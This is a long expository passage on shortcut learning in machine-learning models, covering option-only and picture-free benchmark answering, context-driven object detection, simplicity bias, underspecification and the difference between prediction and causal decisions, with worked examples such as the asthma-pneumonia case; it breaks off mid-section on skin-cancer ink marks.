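Current language models can often answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models this way on three popular benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

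Unlike Gururangan's classifier, these models were not specially trained on the incomplete questions. They can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of these explanations, from three models, to see how the models had reached their answers.

Some models used superficial cues. In one case, a model saw four answer options (a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) but not the question, which was which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The model chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

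More often, the models used less superficial methods, such as ruling out false statements or guessing the missing question. When they guessed an ARC question and chose the right answer, their guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong answer. A model that reconstructs a science question and then answers it uses much of the knowledge the test was designed to measure, so Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw.

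This evidence is limited because the models may have seen the published questions during training, although none of their guesses matched an original word for word. Their written explanations may also leave out what determined their answers. The explanations did mention obvious cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options, but Balepur and colleagues still treat such explanations only as soft evidence.

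*BenchMarker* (2026) found that models did much better on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on questions its toolkit classified as containing shortcuts than on the rest. Models may therefore be able to answer many questions from the options alone because the questions are easy, rather than because they contain shortcuts.

### Answering without the picture

The same problem affects tests of multimodal models, which take text and pictures as input. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models on questions from several benchmarks without showing them the pictures. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, they were right 66.7% of the time. *MMGist* gives two main reasons for such results. The wording may leave only one plausible answer, or the question may ask about something the model already knows.

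Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks. Without the pictures or videos, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their original accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because it doesn't allow for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, for instance, a model that normally scores 70% would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The researchers' figures for GPT-5.1 make it possible to correct for this on three of the benchmarks:

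| Benchmark | Guessing | Without pictures | With pictures | Share of advantage over guessing kept without pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 57% |

About half of the model's advantage over guessing came from the text. This is a lot, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. But it doesn't show that the model ignores pictures when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim it does. Some questions also describe the case in words, so an expert might not always need the picture.

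Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. On MicroVQA, the models' scores fell from 61–69% to 15–23%, about what guessing would give. However, this procedure also removes questions that a model guessed by luck. If three models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time. The researchers removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, and lucky guesses could account for much of that.

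In their most striking experiment, they took a small language model that can't process pictures and trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The result shows that the questions contained enough cues for a model to outscore radiologists by learning how the test was written.

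A check that uses only an untrained model can miss such cues. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends that designers split their test into parts, train a model on the text of all but one part, test it on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. A check that asks the model to guess may also underestimate the problem, because GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the picture without comment.

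Some recent benchmarks depend much more on the pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about everyday scenes, such as why someone in a video stops running after a bus. Models write their own answers, so they can't get clues from answer options. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos but 6.6% without them. Only 4 of the 522 questions were answered correctly on all three attempts without them. On *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean questions with pictures, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 45% to 20% without the pictures.

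A model that needs the picture may still use the wrong part of it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested models with yes-or-no questions, half of which had the answer "no". Without a picture, most of the models answered "no" to nearly everything and scored about 50%. But one of them, LLaVA, still scored 88% with about half of each picture blacked out, compared with 94% with the whole picture. The visible half may often have shown enough of the object, or the model may have inferred the object from its surroundings.

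### Objects that the setting suggests

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, examined how surroundings affect which objects multimodal models detect. One model, Llama 3.2, detected fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes that contained them, but in 83% of hydrant pictures from unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times as likely to falsely detect a hydrant in a street scene as in a random picture.

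The researchers found such cues automatically:

1. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Further questions filter out parts of the object itself and things that are hard to detect.
2. A separate object detector ranks a large collection of photographs by how clearly each one shows the possible cue.
3. The model under test looks at the 50 or 100 highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs and says whether the object is there. The researchers ask in three different wordings.
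4. They compare the two groups, repeat this for each possible cue, and keep the cue with the largest difference.

They did this separately for photographs with and without the object. The results for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, were as follows:

| Model | Recognised the object, with cue | Recognised it, without cue | Reported an absent object, with cue | Reported one, without cue |
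| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

These models are all fairly small and most are old, so the numbers may not apply to the best current ones. Choosing the largest of many differences also exaggerates the effect, although the researchers found that random rankings gave smaller gaps. The drop in recognition is harder to interpret than the false reports. A model may miss a hydrant in a warehouse because it is smaller or partly hidden, but that can't explain why a model reports an object that isn't there.

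Hosseini and colleagues also removed the parts of the input that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35% of the COCO pictures with the cue, 15% of those without it, and about 5% of completely black pictures. These altered inputs were unlike anything in the model's training, which probably raised all the error rates, but the cue still made a difference. The shape of the missing area might also have hinted at the object.

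Warning the models about the cues did not solve the problem. When warned about a specific cue, Qwen2-VL reported absent objects about half as often in pictures with that cue, but it also became slightly worse at recognising objects that were present, especially in pictures without the cue. Simple classifiers trained on the output of the model's image encoder showed a similar gap in recognition, so the problem doesn't come only from the language model.

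### Right once, but not every time

The strongest models now get most simple questions right, but not every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

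The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a group of four questions only if the model answers all of them correctly on each of four tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

Some of this gap is arithmetic, because a model now has to be right on all 16 tries in a group. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, the model would get all 16 right in only about 61% of the groups. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain groups. The models have particular weaknesses, and 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

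A model that relies on cues could produce this pattern. Suppose it counts the mugs and ignores the steam. It will be right when no mug is steaming and wrong on a variant where some are. Its single-try score could still be high if the shortcut happened to give the right answer to most questions.

But the same gap could arise without any shortcut. The model may rely on steam but sometimes fail to detect it because it is faint, or a variant may be harder than the original. Model outputs are also partly random, so answers can differ between tries. When a model gets the same question about the same picture right on one try and wrong on the next, the cue alone can't explain the difference, because it was present both times.

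Consistency doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If none of the four pictures contained a steaming mug, the model that ignores steam would get every question right on every try. To show that the model relies on a cue, researchers would have to vary only the steam and check whether the model makes the errors the shortcut would cause. McCoy and colleagues did the equivalent with their sentences, but the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* aren't designed to isolate a particular cue.

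The scores also don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

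## Why does the proxy win in training and survive a held-out test?

A model can learn to rely on a proxy even when nothing is wrong with the training procedure. If the proxy predicts the recorded labels better than the intended signal does, relying on it is the best way to get a high score. Neural networks sometimes rely on a proxy even when it predicts the labels less well than the intended signal, because the proxy is easier to learn.

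### Two features, worked through

Suppose a model has to sort cases into two equally common classes using two features. The intended signal points to the right class 90% of the time and the proxy 95% of the time. Within each class their errors are independent, so an error in one makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely. Out of 1,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong |
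| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal right | 855 | 45 |
| Signal wrong | 95 | 5 |

A feature that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of the class it points to by r/(1 − r). That factor is 9 for the signal (0.90/0.10) and 19 for the proxy (0.95/0.05). Because the errors are independent, the two factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The best possible classifier therefore computes

score = 2.20·s + 2.94·p

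Here s is +1 or −1 depending on which class the signal indicates, and p is defined the same way for the proxy. The weights are the natural logarithms of 9 and 19, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class.

When the features agree, the odds are 9 × 19 = 171 to 1, so the classifier is 99.4% sure. When they conflict, the proxy's larger weight decides the answer, but the odds are only 19 to 9, so the classifier is 68% sure. The classifier therefore always gives the same answer as the proxy, and the signal affects only its confidence. It scores 95% on a held-out test, against 90% for a model that uses only the signal.

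Now suppose that the proxy is right only half the time at a new site. The classifier is then right half the time too, while the signal alone would still be right 90% of the time. The classifier is also overconfident. When the features agree, it assigns its prediction a probability of 99.4% but is right 90% of the time, and when they conflict, the figures are 68% and 10%. The classifier does worse than the signal alone whenever the proxy is right less than 90% of the time.

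*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. The proxy in this example fits that definition, because it adds information to the signal at 95% and nothing at 50%.

The independence assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but the proxy would win without it. The proxy is right in 50 more cases per 1,000 than the signal, and this difference comes entirely from cases where the two conflict. Following the proxy in those cases is therefore the best policy, however the errors overlap. The overlap only changes how often the two conflict, which can range from 5% to 15% of cases.

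### More data from the same source

The signal and the proxy agree in 860 of the 1,000 cases, so a rule based on either one gives the same answers there. Only the other 140 cases (14%) can show which rule is more accurate. The proxy matches the label in 95 of them and the signal in 45, so the proxy rule is more accurate overall.

Collecting more data from the same source makes training more likely to select the proxy over the signal. With 100 examples, the signal has about a 7% chance of matching more labels than the proxy. With 1,000 examples, the chance is below one in 100,000.

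Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the held-out test, doesn't help either. It makes the result less dependent on one lucky split, but the proxy is right about 95% of the time in every part, so it wins in nearly every round.

The classifier gets all 45 cases wrong in which the proxy is wrong and the signal is right. These cases make up only 4.5% of the test, so an overall score of 95% doesn't reveal the pattern. An evaluator who knew which feature was the proxy could find them, but only with a record of both features for each case.

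Sometimes the training data contain no conflicts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a version of the waterbird pictures in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land. The stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues had the same problem. Such data fall outside the definition above, because the background adds no information once you know the bird, but a model can still learn to use the background.

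Testing on data from a different source helps only if the proxy is less reliable there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared two rankings of popular question-answering models, one by their scores on datasets from other sources and one by how much they relied on known shortcuts. Scores on many of the outside datasets were a good guide to which models relied on shortcuts. Other datasets gave rankings unrelated to shortcut reliance and were less informative than an ordinary test on data like the training data. One likely reason is that different question-answering datasets contain the same types of shortcut.

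### When the proxy is less reliable

The proxy won in the calculation because it was more accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network can also rely on a less accurate feature if that feature is simpler.

One way to define a feature's simplicity is by the boundary a classifier needs to predict the label from it. A simple feature needs one threshold, with all positive examples on one side and all negative examples on the other. For a complex feature, positive and negative examples alternate in bands along a line, so the classifier needs several thresholds, such as six for seven bands. Both kinds of feature can predict the label perfectly.

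The researchers generated data with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which was enough to classify every example. They trained several kinds of network, then shuffled one set of features at a time so that it was no longer related to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

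They found the same pattern in pictures that combined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, with a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle each indicated the class. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

Then the researchers lowered the simple feature's accuracy to 95% by giving 10% of examples a value too close to the threshold to be informative. The complex features were still 100% accurate.

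| Networks of six sizes | Accuracy on new data |
| --- | --- |
| Trained without the simple feature | 100% |
| Trained with it | 94.0–94.9% |
| Trained with it, then tested with it shuffled | about 50% |

Adding a worse feature to the data lowered the networks' accuracy by five percentage points, even after a search over four training settings. The drop shows up in a held-out test, but a developer who sees 95% cannot know that 100% was possible. The networks scored 98.4 to 99.9% on their training data, so they apparently memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the bands.

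The way models are trained partly explains why the proxy wins. With the usual classification loss, each example's correction is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the right class. With two classes, this difference is about 0.5 at the start. Once a simple feature has raised the probability to 0.99, the difference is 0.01, so the correction is a fiftieth as large and the model learns little about harder features. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a small network given one simple feature and one with three bands. The weights on the banded feature barely moved from their random starting values.

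*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to a signal that requires combining two inputs. XOR is true when exactly one of the inputs is true, so neither input predicts the label on its own. When the data also contain a feature with a simple link to the label, that feature competes with the XOR signal during training and eventually suppresses it.

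These datasets are all artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones. The proxy can also have an advantage without being simple in their sense.

### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. Availability might depend on how large the feature is or how often it is repeated.

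To vary a feature's availability independently of how informative it was, the experiment used examples generated from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number was spread across 100 input values and multiplied by a chosen factor. A larger factor made the feature more available but no more informative. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was never right more often.

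Some reliance on the shortcut feature was justified, since it did help predict the label. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

They measured reliance by comparing a model's answers with those of a rule that used only one of the two features, over a grid of 900 combinations of both.

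When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a feature that was right 85% of the time when its amplification factor was 64 times the other feature's. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Purely linear models had almost no bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced one.

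Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for when this should happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network should be more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the two classes are on it. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network should therefore favor the less reliable feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. But the rule predicts only which feature the network favors, not how strongly, and its derivation uses several approximations, so a factor of 1.24 might produce a bias too small to notice.

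In pictures, size had the same effect as amplification. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This could help explain why models so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

To test this on more natural pictures, they trained the same kind of network to classify waterbirds and landbirds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on pictures where bird and background conflicted, far more than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each improved accuracy on those pictures. None of these changes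 affected how well the background predicted the label, so predictivity alone can't explain why the network relied on the background.

### Equal scores, different models

In the cases so far, the proxy's reliability or availability in the data gave it an advantage. In other cases, several rules score equally well on held-out data, and chance events during training decide which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores.

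One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second.

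D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training a model many times with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. They then gave every model a stress test, which uses inputs that differ from the training data in some chosen way.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered pictures. The researchers found similar variation in 30 copies of a larger model that had first been trained on 300 million pictures.

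Pixelation isn't a spurious feature, so this experiment shows that the copies differed, but not that some relied on a shortcut. An experiment with 100 versions of BERT comes closer. All of them identified which noun a pronoun referred to with 96.0 to 96.5% accuracy. The researchers then tested whether the match between a pronoun's gender and a profession swayed the versions, using sentences in which other clues settled the answer. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The versions therefore relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees, and their accuracy gave almost no indication of how much.

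The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. The difference was statistically significant, but there were only 287 images from the new camera.

In the two-feature calculation, the best-scoring classifier has to follow the proxy, so retraining it with new random numbers would reproduce the fault every time. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, some retrained copies may be much better than others, and a suitable stress test could help select them without lowering the held-out score.

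### The data or the training method?

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 image models and concluded that a model's reliance on spurious features depends far more on its training data than on its training method.

They worked with ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of picture:

1. For each category, they took the five internal features that contributed most to one network's predictions. People looked at the pictures and heatmaps for each feature and judged whether it was part of the object or spurious. They found 630 spurious features in 357 categories, such as water in pictures of otters.
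2. They ranked the pictures in each of those categories by how strongly the spurious features were present.
3. For every model, they compared accuracy on the ten pictures with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest.

All 89 models did worse when the cues were weak, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points. This gap varied more between categories than between models, with a variance 3.1 times as large. Models also tended to have large gaps in the same categories, and the average correlation between two models' gaps was 0.69.

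Moayeri and colleagues argue that the models have the same biases because they learned from the same pictures. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training data. Nearly all the models had trained on ImageNet, so the study compares categories, not datasets. Every model was also tested on the same 20 pictures per category, so a picture that was mislabeled or hard for some other reason would affect all their scores and make the gaps look more alike. The main exceptions were the CLIP models, which had trained on a larger collection of captioned pictures. Some of them did better without the cues than their accuracy with the cues would suggest, which fits the claim that training data matter.

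In about 16% of the categories, the cue made accuracy worse. Models were 54 points less accurate on pictures of car wheels when the rest of the car was prominent, presumably because they answered with a type of car. Most of the spurious features the researchers found were legitimate features of another category.

Experiments that change the data provide stronger evidence. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model whose training data is all public. The model often ended its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appeared in 93% of the training answers to such problems. When the researchers removed the phrase from those answers and retrained the model, it stopped using the phrase.

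They did the same with a more harmful habit. Tülu 3 would deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because about 250 of its training examples corrected questions of the same form that contained false claims, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. Removing those examples, or adding ones that accepted true claims, made the model less likely to reject true claims. The added examples work by showing the model questions of the same form that need a different response, much like the 14% of conflicts in the calculation.

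### Larger and pretrained models

Tülu 3 comes in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same example conversations. Murray and colleagues tested three learned habits in each. One was leaving out any introduction to code when the request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed the cues most consistently, but all three sizes had clearly learned them. We would expect this from the calculation, since the proxy predicts the training labels equally well whatever the model's size.

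Comparisons between models with different training are harder to interpret. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 image-input models on 124 misleading cues, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day. They started from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and generated ten new pictures for each cue. Guessing would score 40.7%. The models below are now old.

| Model | Pictures with a misleading cue | Ordinary questions |
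| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 82.7% |

In the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model did no better on the misleading pictures. GPT-4o did twice as well as its smaller version, even though the researchers had chosen the cues partly because they misled GPT-4o. Larger models therefore aren't reliably harder to mislead, though better models may be. The researchers drew the ordinary questions at random from the source benchmarks, so the gap between the columns may partly reflect harder questions about the misleading pictures.

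Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, that is, train it further on the task itself. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining helps models deal with unfamiliar inputs but does not correct a bias in the fine-tuning data. They proved this for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Under their conditions, the final weights are

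ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights in directions where the training inputs do not vary)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining sets the starting weights, so it can affect only the second term.

In the two-feature example, the signal and the proxy sometimes agree and sometimes conflict, so the inputs vary in every direction. Training therefore reaches weights of 2.20 for the signal and 2.94 for the proxy, whatever starting weights pretraining provides. But if the two features never conflict in the fine-tuning data and are both right 95% of the time, the data determine only the sum of the weights, 2.94. If both weights start at zero, they end at 1.47 each. If pretraining has given the signal a weight of 2 and the proxy a weight of 0, they end at 2.47 and 0.47, and the model will follow the signal when the two eventually conflict.

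Experiments with real networks partly support this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet pictures with colours that matched the label in training but not in the test. Pretrained networks did no better on the test than would be expected of networks trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. They did do better than expected when the test pictures were upside down or had tints absent from training. The researchers also compared 55 pretrained models on a new set of photographs closely resembling ImageNet. None exceeded its expected accuracy by more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned pictures. Because this measure adjusts for ordinary accuracy, a pretrained model could still do better overall by being a better classifier.

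*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a case in which pretraining helped. The task was to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the animal's colour was correlated with its species. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch classified mostly by colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet classified mostly by species. ImageNet includes many dogs and cats, so pretraining had already made the intended signal easy to extract. Pretraining did not help with the shampoo bottles, where pretrained networks learned to recognise the phones, presumably because nothing in ImageNet had trained them to detect tiny differences in a printed code.

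Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) includes a task in which language models predict grades from data that contain spurious features. Without worked examples, all the Claude models tested made worse predictions when they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. With a few worked examples in the prompt, all the models predicted more accurately, however long they reasoned. The examples probably helped by showing which features went with which grades, which the models otherwise had to guess.

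## When is it acceptable to predict from a feature that is not a cause?

A word in a shop's name can help inspectors find untaxed cigarettes even if it has no effect on who sells them. Statisticians and economists have long argued about whether such predictions are good enough to act on, and the answer depends mostly on the action. Inspectors choosing which shop to visit only need a good guess about where the cigarettes are, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what will happen to that patient there.

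### The case for prediction

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for judging models by how well they predict in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes that a particular kind of random process produced the data, such as a linear equation plus noise, and estimates its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought it had led them to doubtful conclusions. If the assumed equation describes the world poorly, even carefully estimated coefficients reveal little about the world. Checking accuracy on new cases can at least show that a model predicts badly. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, quotes Breiman's advice to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

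Shmueli argues that explaining and predicting call for different variables. A researcher who wants to explain an outcome chooses variables that are causes according to a theory. A variable is suitable for prediction if it is well measured, closely associated with the outcome and available when the prediction is made. The barrel affects a wine's quality, but it can't be used in a forecast made before the grapes are picked. Gaps in a company's financial statements can help predict fraud even though they don't cause it.

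Even a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than one that includes it. For a numerical outcome, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = noise in the outcome + bias² + variance

Bias is the error from using the wrong equation, and variance is the error from estimating the equation's weights on a limited sample. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a regression that estimates one variable's weight as 1 ± 0.001 and another's as 4 ± 10. Suppose the second weight is 4 and a typical estimate misses it by 10. When that variable equals 1, using the estimate adds about 100 (10²) to the expected squared error, while leaving the variable out adds 16 (4²).

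Kleinberg and colleagues also explain which decisions need only a forecast. One official has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, and another whether to take an umbrella to work. Both care about rain, but only the first needs to know what causes it. In their notation, X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome, and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

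The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the value of the decision for a given outcome. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y, because an umbrella is worth more when it rains. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the decision's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella has no effect on the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the decision depends only on whether the dance causes rain.

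Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good for someone who dies within the year. The researchers used 3,305 variables from patients' earlier insurance claims to predict deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself can cause, because they wanted an outcome that the decision to operate would barely affect. About 4% of all patients died in the period they studied, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. For the riskiest 1%, the article's text gives 56% and its table gives 43.5%.

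The forecast of death is useful whether or not any of its 3,305 variables causes death. In a simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The forecast can't determine whether that tradeoff is acceptable, or whether high-risk patients benefit more from surgery than others while they live. The researchers found no sign that they do, based on how often patients had sought treatment for joint pain.

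In a published reply to Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. One of his examples was estimating how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. A model that predicts cancer accurately under current practice may produce a wrong estimate of that number.

### Asthma and pneumonia

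Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a medical case of this problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data had produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

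Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. The neural networks had probably learned this pattern too, and nobody could inspect them to see what else they had learned. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy. The case is a near miss, because no patient went home on the basis of the rule that asthma lowers risk.

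Some invented numbers show what would have gone wrong:

| Patients | Past care | Risk of death with that care | Risk of death at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 20% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10% | 12% |

A model trained on the hospital's records can learn only the values in the third column. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home the patients with asthma, and 15 more of every 100 of them die. Sending home the other patients instead would have caused 2 more deaths per 100. The model's predictions are exactly right, but they rank the two groups in the wrong order for this decision.

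The reasoning from prediction to decision has three steps:

1. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma die less often than others. This is true.
2. A new patient with asthma therefore has a low risk of dying. This is true if the patient receives the same care as the patients in the records.
3. The hospital can therefore safely send this patient home. This is false, because sending the patient home removes the care on which the second step depended.

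The model estimates the probability of death given asthma and the usual care, but the hospital needs the probability given asthma and no hospital care. In Kleinberg's terms, ∂Y/∂X₀ isn't zero, and the model contains no information about it. A held-out test can't reveal the problem because the held-out patients also received the usual care. Even a record of each patient's treatment wouldn't help if every patient with asthma went to intensive care, since no cases would show what happens to such patients at home.

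The same asthma rule would be fine for other purposes. A hospital that wanted to forecast next winter's pneumonia deaths, and did not plan to change its care, should include asthma because leaving it out would make the forecast worse.

A decision can also affect the outcome without creating this problem, if people already know the effect. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial wants to know whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. Jail prevents most such crimes, so the judge mainly needs a forecast. But the records show only what released defendants did, and jailed defendants may have been different. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They stress that such gains depend on specifying the decision's goal and on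 unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

If a hospital had followed the asthma rule, the resulting deaths would have contradicted the model's predictions, and someone might have noticed. But deaths caused by following a model can also match its predictions, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically for a simple setting. Suppose half of a hospital's cancer patients have fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 40% of these patients and 80% of the others survive. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts both figures correctly. The hospital then stops treating anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, and survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 10%.

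The model's AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse. By this measure the model has improved, even though 30 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die. Comparing predicted and actual survival would reveal a gap, but doctors might conclude that these patients were sicker than the model had estimated. The paper therefore recommends judging such models mainly by how they change treatment and what happens to patients.

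### Ink marks and rulers

Skin-cancer photographs are a harder case. Doctors sometimes draw in purple ink on the skin around a suspicious mole. The ink doesn't cause cancer, but it is evidence that a doctor was worried.

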